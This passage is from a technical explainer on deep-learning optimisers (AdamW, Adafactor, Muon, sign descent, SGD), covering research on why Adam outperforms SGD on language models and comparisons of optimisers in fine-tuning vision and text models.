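In Loshchilov and Hutter's experiments with image classifiers, AdamW's test error was up to 15% lower in relative terms than that of Adam with L2 regularisation. The best learning rate also depended less on the choice of λ, which made tuning easier. Their formula multiplies λ by the learning rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, whereas the form above, which Ranganath also gives, multiplies it by the full η. With a base rate of 0.001, a λ copied from one convention to the other is off by a factor of 1,000.

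Weight decay has very little effect in many fine-tuning runs. At η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, it shrinks each weight by less than 0.05% over 478 steps.

### The first steps of a fine-tuning run

Training programs store m and v separately from the weights. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation describes an optimiser's saved state as including the running averages but not the parameters. Developers who release a model usually publish only the weights, so anyone who fine-tunes it starts with m = 0 and v = 0. Even if the old averages were available, v would describe gradients from pretraining data and batches, and these gradients may differ in size from those in fine-tuning.

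The first step of fine-tuning is therefore sign descent on a single batch. It moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient by almost exactly η, however small the gradient is. For a model with four billion parameters and η = 10⁻⁵, the step has a Euclidean length of about 0.63, regardless of how much the model needs to change for the new task.

Steps are longest at the start for parameters whose gradients are mostly noise. Such a parameter moves by η on the first step, about 0.33η on the tenth and about 0.23η once m has averaged over enough batches. A pretrained network probably has many parameters like this, because it already does most of what the new task requires.

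Warmup raises the learning rate from near zero over the first steps. If it rises linearly over 20 steps, the first step is η/20 long, and a parameter that always moves in the same direction travels 10.5η during the warmup instead of 20η. Ranganath gives two reasons why this matters most for adaptive optimisers such as Adam: their moment estimates are inaccurate at first, and large language models can be numerically unstable early in training. Warmup shortens the steps while m and v accumulate more gradients, but it does not improve the directions of those early steps.

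In a short run, the earliest gradients may still strongly affect v at the end. After 80 steps with β₂ = 0.999, the first squared gradient still has 92% of the weight of the last one, compared with less than 2% with β₂ = 0.95.

In LoRA, Adam's moments must start at zero because the matrices A and B are new. B usually starts at zero too, so that the product BA initially leaves the network unchanged. This makes the initial gradient of A zero, so on the first step each entry of B moves by η and A doesn't move. On the second step the gradient of A is tiny, because it is proportional to the small new values in B, but Adam still moves each entry of A by about 0.74η.

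### From Adam to its relatives

Several other optimisers differ from Adam in which averages they keep and how they normalise the step. The last column of the table gives the norm, a measure of the size of a change to the weights, under which each rule is steepest descent when it uses only the current gradient.

| Optimiser | Running averages | Direction of the step | Norm without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
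| SGD with momentum | m | m | Euclidean |
| Sign descent with momentum | m | sign(m) | Largest single change |
| RMSProp | v | g/√v | Largest single change |
| Adam | m and v | m̂/√v̂ | Largest single change |
| Adafactor | Row and column sums of v | g/√v, with v approximated | No exact match |
| Muon | m | m with its singular values made nearly equal | Spectral |

RMSProp, which Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented in a 2012 lecture, is Adam with β₁ = 0 and no bias correction. Bernstein and Newhouse quote Tieleman and Hinton's description of it as "the mini-batch version of just using the sign of the gradient". Some programs add momentum to RMSProp by averaging the gradients after dividing them by √v, whereas Adam averages them before dividing.

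Sign descent with momentum, also called Signum, uses only the sign of m. It moves every parameter by η, including those whose gradients are mostly noise, for which Adam would take a shorter step. Signum trains language models almost as well as Adam.

The norms describe the direction of a step better than its length. If the penalty is on the square of the largest single change, the best step is the sign of the gradient times η times the sum of all absolute slopes. For a gradient of (100, 1), both parameters move by 101η, and the steps shrink as the gradient does. Adam and Signum leave out the sum and use η alone. The match also holds only when averaging is off, and Bernstein and Newhouse say the exact role of the averages is still an open problem.

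*Adafactor* (2018) reduces the memory needed for v. For a weight matrix with n rows and m columns, it stores running averages of the row sums and column sums of the squared gradients, which takes n + m numbers instead of n × m. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adafactor estimates each entry of v by multiplying its row sum by its column sum and dividing by the sum of all the row sums.

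Suppose the true v has rows (8, 2) and (4, 1). The row sums are 10 and 5, the column sums are 12 and 3, and the total is 15. The estimate for the first entry is 10 × 12/15 = 8, and the other three are also exact because the second row is a multiple of the first. For rows (9, 1) and (1, 4), the estimates are (6.7, 3.3) and (3.3, 1.7). The two parameters whose true v is 1 then move 55% as far as they would with the full v.

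*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains that Adafactor also drops the first moment to save more memory and scales its steps to the size of the weights. Its learning rate therefore sets the size of a step relative to the weights, so a value tuned for AdamW can't be reused for Adafactor.

### How Muon orthogonalises a matrix

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers, while Muon accounts for what the matrix does to its input. The singular value decomposition factors any matrix G as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are the output directions they map to. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which are the amounts by which the matrix scales each input direction. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

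Bernstein and Newhouse prove that steepest descent under the spectral norm moves a weight matrix along −UVᵀ, which is the negative gradient with every singular value set to 1. They motivate this norm by showing that, for a linear layer with squared-error loss, the loss after a change to the weights is at most its linear approximation plus a multiple of the squared spectral norm of the change. Minimising this upper bound gives a step along −UVᵀ.

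The gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the matrix's entries, so its step keeps the 2:1 ratio between the singular values. Sign descent changes all four weights by the same amount. Its step has singular values 2 and 0, and does not change the layer's output for the input (1, −1). The orthogonalised gradient is the identity matrix. It acts equally strongly in both directions and does not change the off-diagonal weights, even though their slopes are not zero.

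PyTorch's version of Muon computes a step for a weight matrix W with gradient G as follows:

B ← μB + G  
O ← orthogonalise(G + μB)  
W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηsO

B is a momentum buffer with μ = 0.95 by default, and G + μB is the Nesterov form of momentum. As in AdamW, λ is decoupled weight decay, and the scaling factor s depends on the matrix's shape.

Computing the decomposition itself at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides the matrix by its Euclidean length, which brings all singular values to 1 or below, and then repeats this line five times:

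X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

where a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. Each pass leaves U and V unchanged and replaces every singular value s by as + bs³ + cs⁵. Small values grow by a factor of about 3.4 per pass until they catch up with the large ones.

| Singular value at the start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
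| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

After five passes, a direction that began a hundred times weaker than another is equally strong, and one that began a thousand times weaker is two thirds as strong. The values never settle at 1, and those that have caught up stay between about 0.7 and 1.2. Jordan (2024) notes in a code comment that the coefficients were chosen to make small values grow quickly, and that speeding up this growth worked well in practice even past the point where the values stopped converging exactly to 1. A simpler iteration in Bernstein and Newhouse's paper, X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, converges to exactly 1, but five passes raise a singular value of 0.01 only to 0.076.

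Like Adam, Muon takes steps that do not depend on the scale of the loss. It also strengthens weak directions, whether they come from the task or from batch noise, so it relies on the momentum buffer to average out the noise first.

Accurate orthogonalisation may not be the main reason Muon works. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compares several such optimisers and finds that Muon follows the steepest spectral direction most accurately, but that this accuracy alone does not explain how well the optimisers perform.

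Muon's orthogonalisation needs the whole matrix at once, whereas Adam can update each number separately. *MuonBP* (2026) points out that when a matrix is split across several processors, the processors have to exchange its parts before each step, which makes Muon's steps slower than Adam's. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, but each step takes more computation.

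The scaling factor s determines whether a learning rate for AdamW also suits Muon. The entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 orthogonal matrix are typically about 1/64 in size, so without scaling Muon would change each weight by about 0.016η. One PyTorch option, which follows Moonshot's implementation, multiplies the step by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side. The typical change is then 0.2η for a matrix of any shape, close to the 0.23η that Adam produces for a parameter with pure-noise gradients. PyTorch's default follows Jordan's original version, which applies no scaling to a square matrix. With the default, a learning rate copied from AdamW would give the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix steps about one-thirteenth as long as with Moonshot's option.

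## Why SGD falls behind Adam on language models, and when it does not

When researchers train a language model from scratch, SGD usually ends at a higher loss than Adam, even with momentum and a well-tuned learning rate. They call this difference the Adam–SGD gap. On convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them, the gap is small or SGD does better. Between 2019 and 2024, several groups each traced the gap to a different property of text or of language models. Experiments since 2025 have found that it also depends on the batch size, and that with small batches it can disappear or reverse. Most of these studies use SGD with momentum.

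### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

One early proposed explanation was noise in the batch gradients. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) compared this noise in BERT, an early language model, and ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. They held the weights at their starting values and measured how far each batch's gradient was from the full gradient. The distances were all similar for ResNet50, but some of BERT's were many times larger than its typical one. The estimated variance of BERT's noise had still not settled after almost ten million samples.

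Such noise is called heavy-tailed, and its variance can be infinite. Suppose the chance of an error larger than s is s^(−1.5). Errors above 100 are then 32 times rarer than errors above 10, but their squares are about 100 times larger. Larger errors therefore add more to the average square despite being rarer, and the average is infinite. With such noise, a single SGD step on the loss ½x² makes the expected squared gradient infinite at any fixed learning rate. Clipping prevents this, and Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SGD with clipping converges under heavy-tailed noise about as fast as any algorithm can. They suggested that Adam's advantage comes from a similar protection.

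In their experiments, however, clipping the whole gradient sped SGD up without closing the gap with Adam. They beat Adam on BERT only with a method that clips each parameter's gradient separately, which suggests that protection from bad batches does not fully explain Adam's advantage.

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether gradient noise causes the gap between SGD and Adam. To remove the noise, they trained networks on two image tasks and three language tasks with larger and larger batches, up to the full dataset. The gap should have shrunk if noise caused it, but on the language tasks it stayed as large or grew. Adam made faster progress per step as the batches grew, whereas SGD's progress per step barely changed.

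The full-batch runs were short and used a constant learning rate, so they may describe only the beginning of training. Even so, batch noise cannot explain a gap that exists without it, as *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) also points out. Heavy-tailed noise may still make small-batch training harder. According to *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026), theorists cannot yet fully explain why adaptive methods such as Adam work so well under such noise.

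### How much sign descent accounts for

With the noise gone, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested two simpler rules to find which part of Adam was responsible for the remaining gap. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, which changes how far the weights move but not the direction. Sign descent also changes the direction. At full batch, normalisation helped somewhat, while sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap and beat Adam on some tasks. At small batches, sign descent could be worse than plain SGD.

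Orvieto and Gower repeated the comparison in a more realistic setting, training a model with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens in batches of 256 sequences. Tuning the learning rate and momentum of each rule took 582 training runs.

| Optimiser | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 53.6 |
| SGD with momentum, whole gradient clipped | 37.8 |
| Sign descent | 36.8 |
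| SGD with momentum, each parameter clipped | 33.4 |
| RMSProp | 27.0 |
| Sign descent with momentum | 23.2 |
| Adam | 21.9 |

Sign descent with momentum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between unclipped SGD with momentum and Adam, or 91% if the SGD is clipped. Adam still needs only three quarters of the training budget to reach the same perplexity as sign descent with momentum. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because Adam takes shorter steps for parameters whose gradients are mostly noise. Without momentum, sign descent does hardly better than clipped SGD.

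### Rare tokens

These results did not explain why moving every parameter by a similar amount helps so much with text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed that the reason is word frequency. The kth most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Rare words together make up a large part of the data, even though each one is negligible by itself.

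A simplified version of the argument uses one common token that makes up half the data and 1,000 rare tokens that make up 0.05% each. Each token has a parameter w, which starts at 1, and a loss ½w². The total loss weights each token's loss by its frequency, so the curvature is 0.5 for the common token and 0.0005 for each rare one. Gradient descent with η = 2 brings the common token's parameter to zero in one step. It shrinks each rare token's parameter by only 0.1% per step, so reaching 1% of the starting value takes about 4,600 steps. A learning rate of 4 or more would stop the common token's parameter from converging. Sign descent with η = 0.01 brings all 1,001 parameters to zero in 100 steps, because a token's frequency does not affect the sign of its gradient.

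The same pattern appeared in training GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 125 million parameters. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on tokens of every frequency.

One experiment recreated the imbalance in images to separate word frequency from other properties of language models. It started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and stamping a barcode in a corner. On the original digits, a convolutional network reached zero loss with either gradient descent or Adam. On the extended set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. These runs used full batches, so the difference did not come from small batches missing the rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight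 in the loss helped SGD.

The experiments show that class imbalance can produce a gap, but not that it causes every gap. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues say that other properties of the data and the network probably contribute. Imbalance is harmless when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, because the network then learns each example independently and gradient descent fits the common and rare classes equally fast.

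### Curvature that differs between parameter blocks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Nearly all language models are Transformers, which combine attention layers with fully connected ones. Their parameters fall into blocks, such as the embedding table or a matrix in an attention layer. The researchers estimated that Transformers and convolutional networks have similar curvatures when each network is taken as a whole, but that the range of curvatures differs widely between the blocks of a Transformer and is similar across those of a convolutional network.

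They then built two quadratic losses with the same nine curvatures in different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4,998, 4,999, 5,000 |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4,998 | 2, 100, 4,999 | 3, 101, 5,000 |

The condition number is 5,000 in both cases, so classical theory guarantees the same slow convergence for gradient descent. Adam without momentum was much faster than gradient descent when the blocks differed and about equally fast when they were similar. When the blocks differ, curvatures within each block vary at most threefold, so a separate learning rate for each block removes most of the difficulty. When they are similar, every block contains both steep and shallow directions, and a single rate cannot suit all the directions in a block.

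Adam's advantage here came entirely from differences between blocks. Inside each block, the steep directions did not line up with the parameters, and Adam's rescaling made the condition number 7 to 19 times worse. Zhang later found that the rescaling works better the closer the Hessian is to diagonal. In the small networks Zhang examined, training moved the Hessian towards nearly independent blocks, roughly one for each neuron.

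Zhang, Chen and colleagues also computed the average distance between the curvature distributions of a network's blocks before training. It was about 0.1 for convolutional networks, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for an image Transformer, and the gap between SGD and Adam tended to be larger when the distance was larger. They proposed using this distance to predict whether SGD would do badly. But the gap also depends on batch size, which does not affect a measurement taken before training.

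### Small batches close the gap

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions under which SGD with momentum works on language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens each. Well-tuned SGD with momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but fell far behind at 1,024.

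Because the number of tokens was fixed, the largest batch allowed only about 2,500 steps, compared with about 40,000 for the smallest. The researchers therefore also varied the number of steps at each batch size. SGD with momentum kept improving with longer training and could eventually catch up, so large batches mainly slowed its progress. It even beat Adam on a 410-million-parameter model after 500,000 steps with batches of 8, and on a one-billion-parameter model after 850,000 steps with batches of 16. In 2025, Marek and colleagues tested batches as small as one and also found that the gap nearly vanishes when batches are small.

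None of the earlier explanations accounts for this on its own. Smaller batches are noisier, so if heavy-tailed noise caused the gap, the gap should widen as batches shrink. Rare tokens make up about the same share of small batches as of large ones, yet Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with momentum had particular trouble with them only at the large batch size. When they added noise to the two block arrangements, larger batches helped Adam in both, although the gap was widest when the blocks differed. Differences in curvature therefore seem to amplify an effect of batch size that exists without them.

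To find out what goes wrong at large batches, researchers combined the length of one optimiser's step with the direction of the other's. Steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length did about as badly as SGD with momentum. This explains why clipping the whole gradient, which leaves its direction unchanged, helps so little at large batches.

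Their explanation for the effect of batch size starts with how often the slope estimated from a batch has the correct sign. Suppose the noise in a parameter's slope on a single example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation 100 times the size of the true slope.

| Batch size | Chance of the right sign | Average step of sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 0.008η |
| 100 | 54% | 0.08η |
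| 10,000 | 84% | 0.68η |

The average step of sign descent grows with the square root of the batch size until the sign is nearly always right, so a batch 100 times larger makes the step about ten times longer. The average step of SGD is η times the true slope at any batch size. If the amount of data is fixed, a batch 100 times larger means 100 times fewer steps, so sign descent covers about a tenth of the distance it would have covered with the small batch, and SGD covers a hundredth.

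When batches are small, SGD can make up for this with a higher learning rate, because the highest stable learning rate rises with the batch size. At large batches, it stops rising. Adam resembles sign descent closely enough that the same reasoning probably applies to it.

### Four kinds of data under the same tuning

Most of this evidence came from text, and the studies tuned their optimisers differently. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared Adam and SGD with momentum on text, images, the human genome and molecules. They trained a Transformer and at least one other kind of network on each type of data. For every batch size they tuned both optimisers' learning rate and momentum, keeping Adam's β₁ and β₂ equal so that each had two settings to tune. They clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1. They used no weight decay in the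 main runs, and adding it to some of them did not change the pattern.

| Data | Network | Batch size | Final training loss of SGD with momentum, relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Transformer (GPT) | 1,024 | 8% higher |
| Web text | Convolutional | 1,024 | 10% higher |
| Human genome, five symbols | Transformer (GPT) | 256 | 11% higher |
| Molecules | Graph Transformer | 1,024 | 20% higher |
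| Images | Vision Transformer | 256 | 12% lower |
| Images | ResNet50 | 1,024 | 13% lower |

For the GPT on web text, the 8% gap is a difference of 0.31 in loss, or 37% higher perplexity. The convolutional text model was the same network with each attention layer replaced by a gated convolution, so the gap can occur without attention.

The gap does not require rare tokens either. The genome model read one letter at a time, using the four letters of DNA and a fifth symbol for unknown positions. The four letters are about equally common, yet SGD with momentum still ended 11% higher than Adam. Grouping the letters into vocabularies of 257 and 4,097 tokens with very uneven frequencies did not remove the gap. Adam also did better at predicting a property of a molecule, a task that involves no classes.

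Rare classes do not guarantee a gap between SGD and Adam. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment by Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues with a Transformer on an imbalanced set of images, and found a loss gap of 0.183. When they modernised the network and clipped the gradient, the gap shrank to 0.012.

The result for the vision Transformer counts against the idea that a mixture of different blocks always favours Adam. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers inferred the mixture from the network's design and did not report the curvature of its blocks. In a separate experiment, they turned ResNet50 step by step into something closer to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. They replaced its normalisation layers, then its activation function, and then its dense convolutions with ones that treat each channel separately. These changes made the network harder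 to train using SGD with momentum, whose loss rose from 5.34 to 6.79, while Adam's barely changed, from 6.13 to 6.07. As a result, the loss for SGD with momentum went from 13% lower than Adam's to 12% higher.

They also trained some layers of the GPT with Adam and the rest with SGD with momentum. Using Adam only for the output layer removed 69% of the gap, and using it only for the embeddings removed 33%. Using it for the output layer, embeddings and normalisation layers left a gap of 1%. The output layer has one row of weights for each token, so this result fits the rare-token explanation well, even though rare tokens cannot explain the genome result.

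In nearly every combination of data and network, the advantage moved from SGD with momentum towards Adam as the batch grew. The crossover batch size, at which the two perform equally well, was highest for images with every network tested, and the pattern held for a 250-million-parameter GPT and a 128-million-parameter vision Transformer. Some combinations had no crossover within the range tested. The GPT did better with Adam on the five-symbol genome even at a batch size of 1, while ResNet50 did better with SGD with momentum on images even at 65,536.

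The size of SGD's advantage at small batches depends partly on Adam's tuning. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tuned β₁ and β₂ separately for the GPT on web text, Adam came close to SGD with momentum, but it needed a β₂ of 0.999 at batch size 16 and 0.9999 at batch size 1. They interpret this as Adam turning into SGD, because v hardly changes when β₂ is close to 1. But v can still differ between parameters even if it hardly changes over time, so Adam may keep a separate step size for each one. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95, which may have put Adam at a disadvantage in their small-batch runs.

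Tuning may have affected the large-batch results too. For the GPT on web text, the learning rates in the main search were ten times apart, so the best one tested could be off by a factor of about three. SGD's results were more sensitive to the learning rate, so a coarse search probably hurts it more. The 8% is therefore a rough figure.

### A model of the crossover batch size

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical model. It replaces Adam with sign descent with momentum. Since their runs clip the gradient, it replaces SGD with a version that divides the momentum by its length, called normalised SGD. The model then compares upper bounds on how large the gradient can still be at the end of training, using results that Kovalev proved in 2025. Apart from constant factors, the bound for either rule is

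(Lδ)^¼ (ρσ)^½ / T^¼ + (ρσ)² / (LδTB)^½ + (Lδ)^¾ B / ((ρσ)^½ T^¾)

Here δ is how far the initial loss is above the minimum, σ is the noise in a single example's gradient, T is the total number of examples and B is the batch size. The factor ρ is 1 for normalised SGD and √d for sign descent, where d is the number of parameters. Larger batches reduce the term with B in its denominator, which comes from gradient noise, but increase the term with B in its numerator, because the same data then allows fewer steps.

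L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For normalised SGD it is L₂, the sharpness. For sign descent it is L∞, the largest possible total change in the slopes when no parameter moves by more than one unit.

In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvatures of 100 and 1 along the axes, L₂ is 100. Moving both parameters by one unit changes their slopes by 100 and 1, so L∞ is 101. If the valley is rotated by 45 degrees, the same move changes each slope by 100, so L∞ rises to 200 while L₂ stays at 100. The ratio r = L∞/L₂ is close to 1 when the steep directions line up with the parameters and larger when they do not, up to a maximum of d.

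At very large batches the cost of taking fewer steps dominates. Substituting the two versions of L and ρ shows that this cost is lower for sign descent when r is below d^⅓. The model therefore has these outcomes:

- If r is above d^⅓, normalised SGD has the lower bound at every batch size.
- If r is below d^⅓, sign descent has the lower bound once the batch is large enough. Depending on the noise, the amount of data and the initial loss, it may already be ahead at a batch size of 1, in which case there is no crossover.

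For two parameters, the threshold is about 1.26. The aligned valley, with r = 1.01, favours sign descent at large batches, and the rotated valley, with r = 2, favours normalised SGD. With the paper's illustrative values of d = 1,000, T = 1,000,000, δ = 10, σ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1, the crossover is at a batch size of about 260 for r = 2, 580 for r = 5 and 3,600 for r = 9. There is no crossover above r = 10.

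The paper also relates r to how unequal the curvatures are. If the steep directions line up with the parameters and the jth largest curvature is proportional to 1/j^p, then in a large network r is below the threshold when p is greater than ⅔. With p that large, a few directions are much steeper than the rest. A flatter distribution of curvatures favours normalised SGD.

The model broadly matches the experiments. Most combinations of data and network had a crossover, the genome GPT behaved like a case in which sign descent leads from the start, and ResNet50 behaved like a case with r above the threshold. However, the researchers did not measure r for these networks, so they assigned each one to a case after seeing the result.

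The derivation bounds the sum of the absolute slopes for sign descent but the gradient's Euclidean length, which can be up to √d times smaller, for normalised SGD, so comparing the two bounds does not directly show which rule reaches the lower loss. The formula also assumes that momentum gives only a small weight to the newest gradient. In the example with a crossover at 260, the derivation's formula gives a weight of about 8 for normalised SGD, although the weight cannot exceed 1. The omitted constants could change that number, but for now the model is more useful for explaining why a crossover might exist than for predicting where it will be.

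### What should carry over to fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that started with random weights. In one exception, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a question-answering task. SGD fell behind Adam there too, and the gap grew with the batch size.

An experiment by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues resembles fine-tuning because it switches optimisers partway through training. They trained a GPT on web text with Adam, stopped at several points, and continued from each with either Adam or SGD with momentum while lowering the learning rate to zero. The runs that switched to SGD with momentum ended at a higher loss, so starting from weights that Adam had already improved was not enough to close the gap. In a second version, the model went through a small set of stories 80 times, and both optimisers brought the training loss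 close to zero, though SGD took longer. Someone who fine-tunes for many epochs on a small dataset may see little difference in the final training loss.

The differences in curvature between blocks seem to persist after pretraining, but in a weaker form. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured them as a distance of about 19 between the blocks of a pretrained GPT-2, compared with 83 before pretraining. When they fine-tuned that model, SGD with momentum reached a loss similar to Adam's, but more slowly. Heavy-tailed noise may also matter less, since Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues saw BERT's gradient errors become more uniform in size as training went on.

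Rare tokens should cause less trouble when the network has already learned them in pretraining. The problem could return if the fine-tuning data contain many tokens that were rare or absent in pretraining, such as words from another language or new symbols the developer has added to the vocabulary.

The effect of batch size is the finding most likely to carry over to fine-tuning, because the argument about signs does not depend on where the weights start. A batch of 128 examples with 250 answer tokens each has 32,000 tokens, which is about the batch size at which Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with momentum matched Adam. But they trained their model for about 40,000 steps, and a fine-tuning run may take only a few hundred. SGD catches up in such a short run only if the weights don't have to move far. The crossover batch sizes from pretraining are a poor guide to fine-tuning, because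 they depend on the data, the network and the length of the run.

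## Choosing an optimiser for the new task

The choice of an optimiser for fine-tuning has to rest mainly on comparisons made in fine-tuning. Four such comparisons cover image classification, text classification, learning from a handful of images, and reinforcement learning. Their results seem to disagree, as AdamW clearly beats SGD in the first two, fails badly in the third and roughly ties in the fourth. The learning rates the researchers tried explain much of the disagreement.

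The studies of ordinary image and text classification date from 2022 and 2024 and used networks far smaller than today's language models. They are mainly of historical interest, but both show what can make SGD look bad.

### Vision models and their first layer

In 2022 many people still fine-tuned vision models using SGD with momentum, which needs less memory than AdamW. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, using seven pretrained networks and five datasets. Each dataset had one test set of images like the training images and another of images that differed in a known way, such as photographs when the training images were sketches. For every combination, the researchers tried six learning rates and kept the one that did best on held-out images like the training images.

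The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets for one version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text.

| Fine-tuning method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| AdamW | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| SGD with momentum, embedding layer frozen | 92.1% | 75.9% |
| SGD, embedding layer frozen | 92.2% | 76.9% |

The embedding layer turns small patches of the image into vectors. It holds about 0.7% of the parameters in a network of this size, but freezing it at its pretrained values removed almost all of the gap between SGD and AdamW.

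Kumar and colleagues found this remedy by measuring each layer's gradient before fine-tuning. In the networks on which SGD did badly, the embedding layer's gradient was much larger than the other layers'. With a single learning rate, SGD then either changes the embedding layer too much or leaves the rest of the network undertrained, whereas AdamW evens out the difference.

If this explanation is right, freezing the layer should help SGD much more than AdamW. Freezing raised average accuracy on shifted images across all seven networks from 72.0% to 76.7% for SGD with momentum, but only from 76.0% to 76.5% for AdamW.

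The large gradients seem to come from pretraining. When Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet separately with SGD and AdamW, the first layer had unusually large gradients only in the AdamW version. That version also did worse on shifted images when they fine-tuned it with SGD. The study included two older ResNets that their developers had pretrained with SGD, and the two optimisers performed about equally well in fine-tuning them (74.6% for SGD with momentum and 74.5% for AdamW on the larger one). This is an early example of the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers that researchers now debate for AdamW and Muon.

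Results varied widely around the averages. On the sketches and photographs, SGD's mean accuracy on shifted images had a 90% confidence interval of ±18 points, and this dataset accounted for about 40% of AdamW's lead in the table. SGD also beat AdamW in some comparisons. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it reached 94.0% on shifted animal photographs, compared with 90.3% for AdamW. These photographs resemble the network's pretraining images, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that SGD does better when the new data are close to the pretraining data.

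### Text classification

In *Should I try multiple optimizers when fine-tuning pre-trained Transformers for NLP tasks?*, Gkouti, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2024) compared seven optimisers on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They used DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, two small networks that classify text rather than generate it. For each optimiser, they tried 30 combinations of settings on each of five random splits of the data, always with a batch size of 4 and a constant learning rate.

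Five of the seven optimisers were adaptive: Adam, AdamW, Nadam, AdaMax and AdaBound. With DistilBERT, they hardly differed after tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether the network can tell if one sentence follows from another, AdaMax scored 70.4% and the other four scored between 72.0% and 72.3%. Tuning only the learning rate worked about as well as tuning everything; AdamW scored 72.20% with the former and 72.17% with the latter. Gkouti and colleagues therefore recommend using Adam, AdamW or Nadam and tuning only the learning rate.

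SGD did worse, especially without momentum. The table compares accuracy at default settings with accuracy after tuning only the learning rate. In SST-2, the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Optimiser | SST-2, tuned | SST-2, default | MNLI, tuned | MNLI, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.9% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 35.3% |
| Adam | 91.8% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 35.3% |
| SGD with momentum | 89.8% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
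| SGD | 86.2% | 86.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |

On MNLI, which has three equally common answers, plain SGD did only about ten points better than guessing. But the search only tried learning rates up to 0.001, and on three of the five tasks the chosen rates averaged more than 0.00095. Higher rates would probably have done better.

The runs with momentum also suggest that the ceiling on the learning rate was too low for plain SGD. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 can make steps up to ten times longer, so SGD with momentum could behave like plain SGD at a rate of 0.01 under the same ceiling. It scored 67.3% on MNLI at a rate close to the ceiling. When the search could also change the coefficient, it selected about 0.99, which allows much longer steps still, and the score rose to 68.8%. Plain SGD could not take steps that long, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform with proper tuning.

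The adaptive optimisers may have had room to improve as well, since their search covered learning rates only up to 10⁻⁵ and AdamW's average choice on MNLI was 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. With only 30 trials, tuning could also lower the score. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement on which guessing scores zero, plain SGD scored 0.33 at its default learning rate and 0.09 after tuning.

Comparing the optimisers at their default settings gives a misleading ranking. All seven have default learning rates of 0.001 or 0.002, about a hundred times higher than the rates that suited Adam and AdamW. At the defaults, these two learned practically nothing on SST-2, where always answering "positive" gives 55%. Gkouti and colleagues therefore recommend SGD with momentum to anyone who cannot tune. With a lower learning rate, however, Adam was among the best optimisers for fine-tuning Transformers.

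### A few labelled images per class

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. It compares an image with short captions, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the best match. Someone with one to sixteen labelled images per class can try to improve on this by fine-tuning. Most papers on the problem recommend training a small add-on such as LoRA rather than the whole network, arguing that training all the parameters on so few images will cause overfitting.

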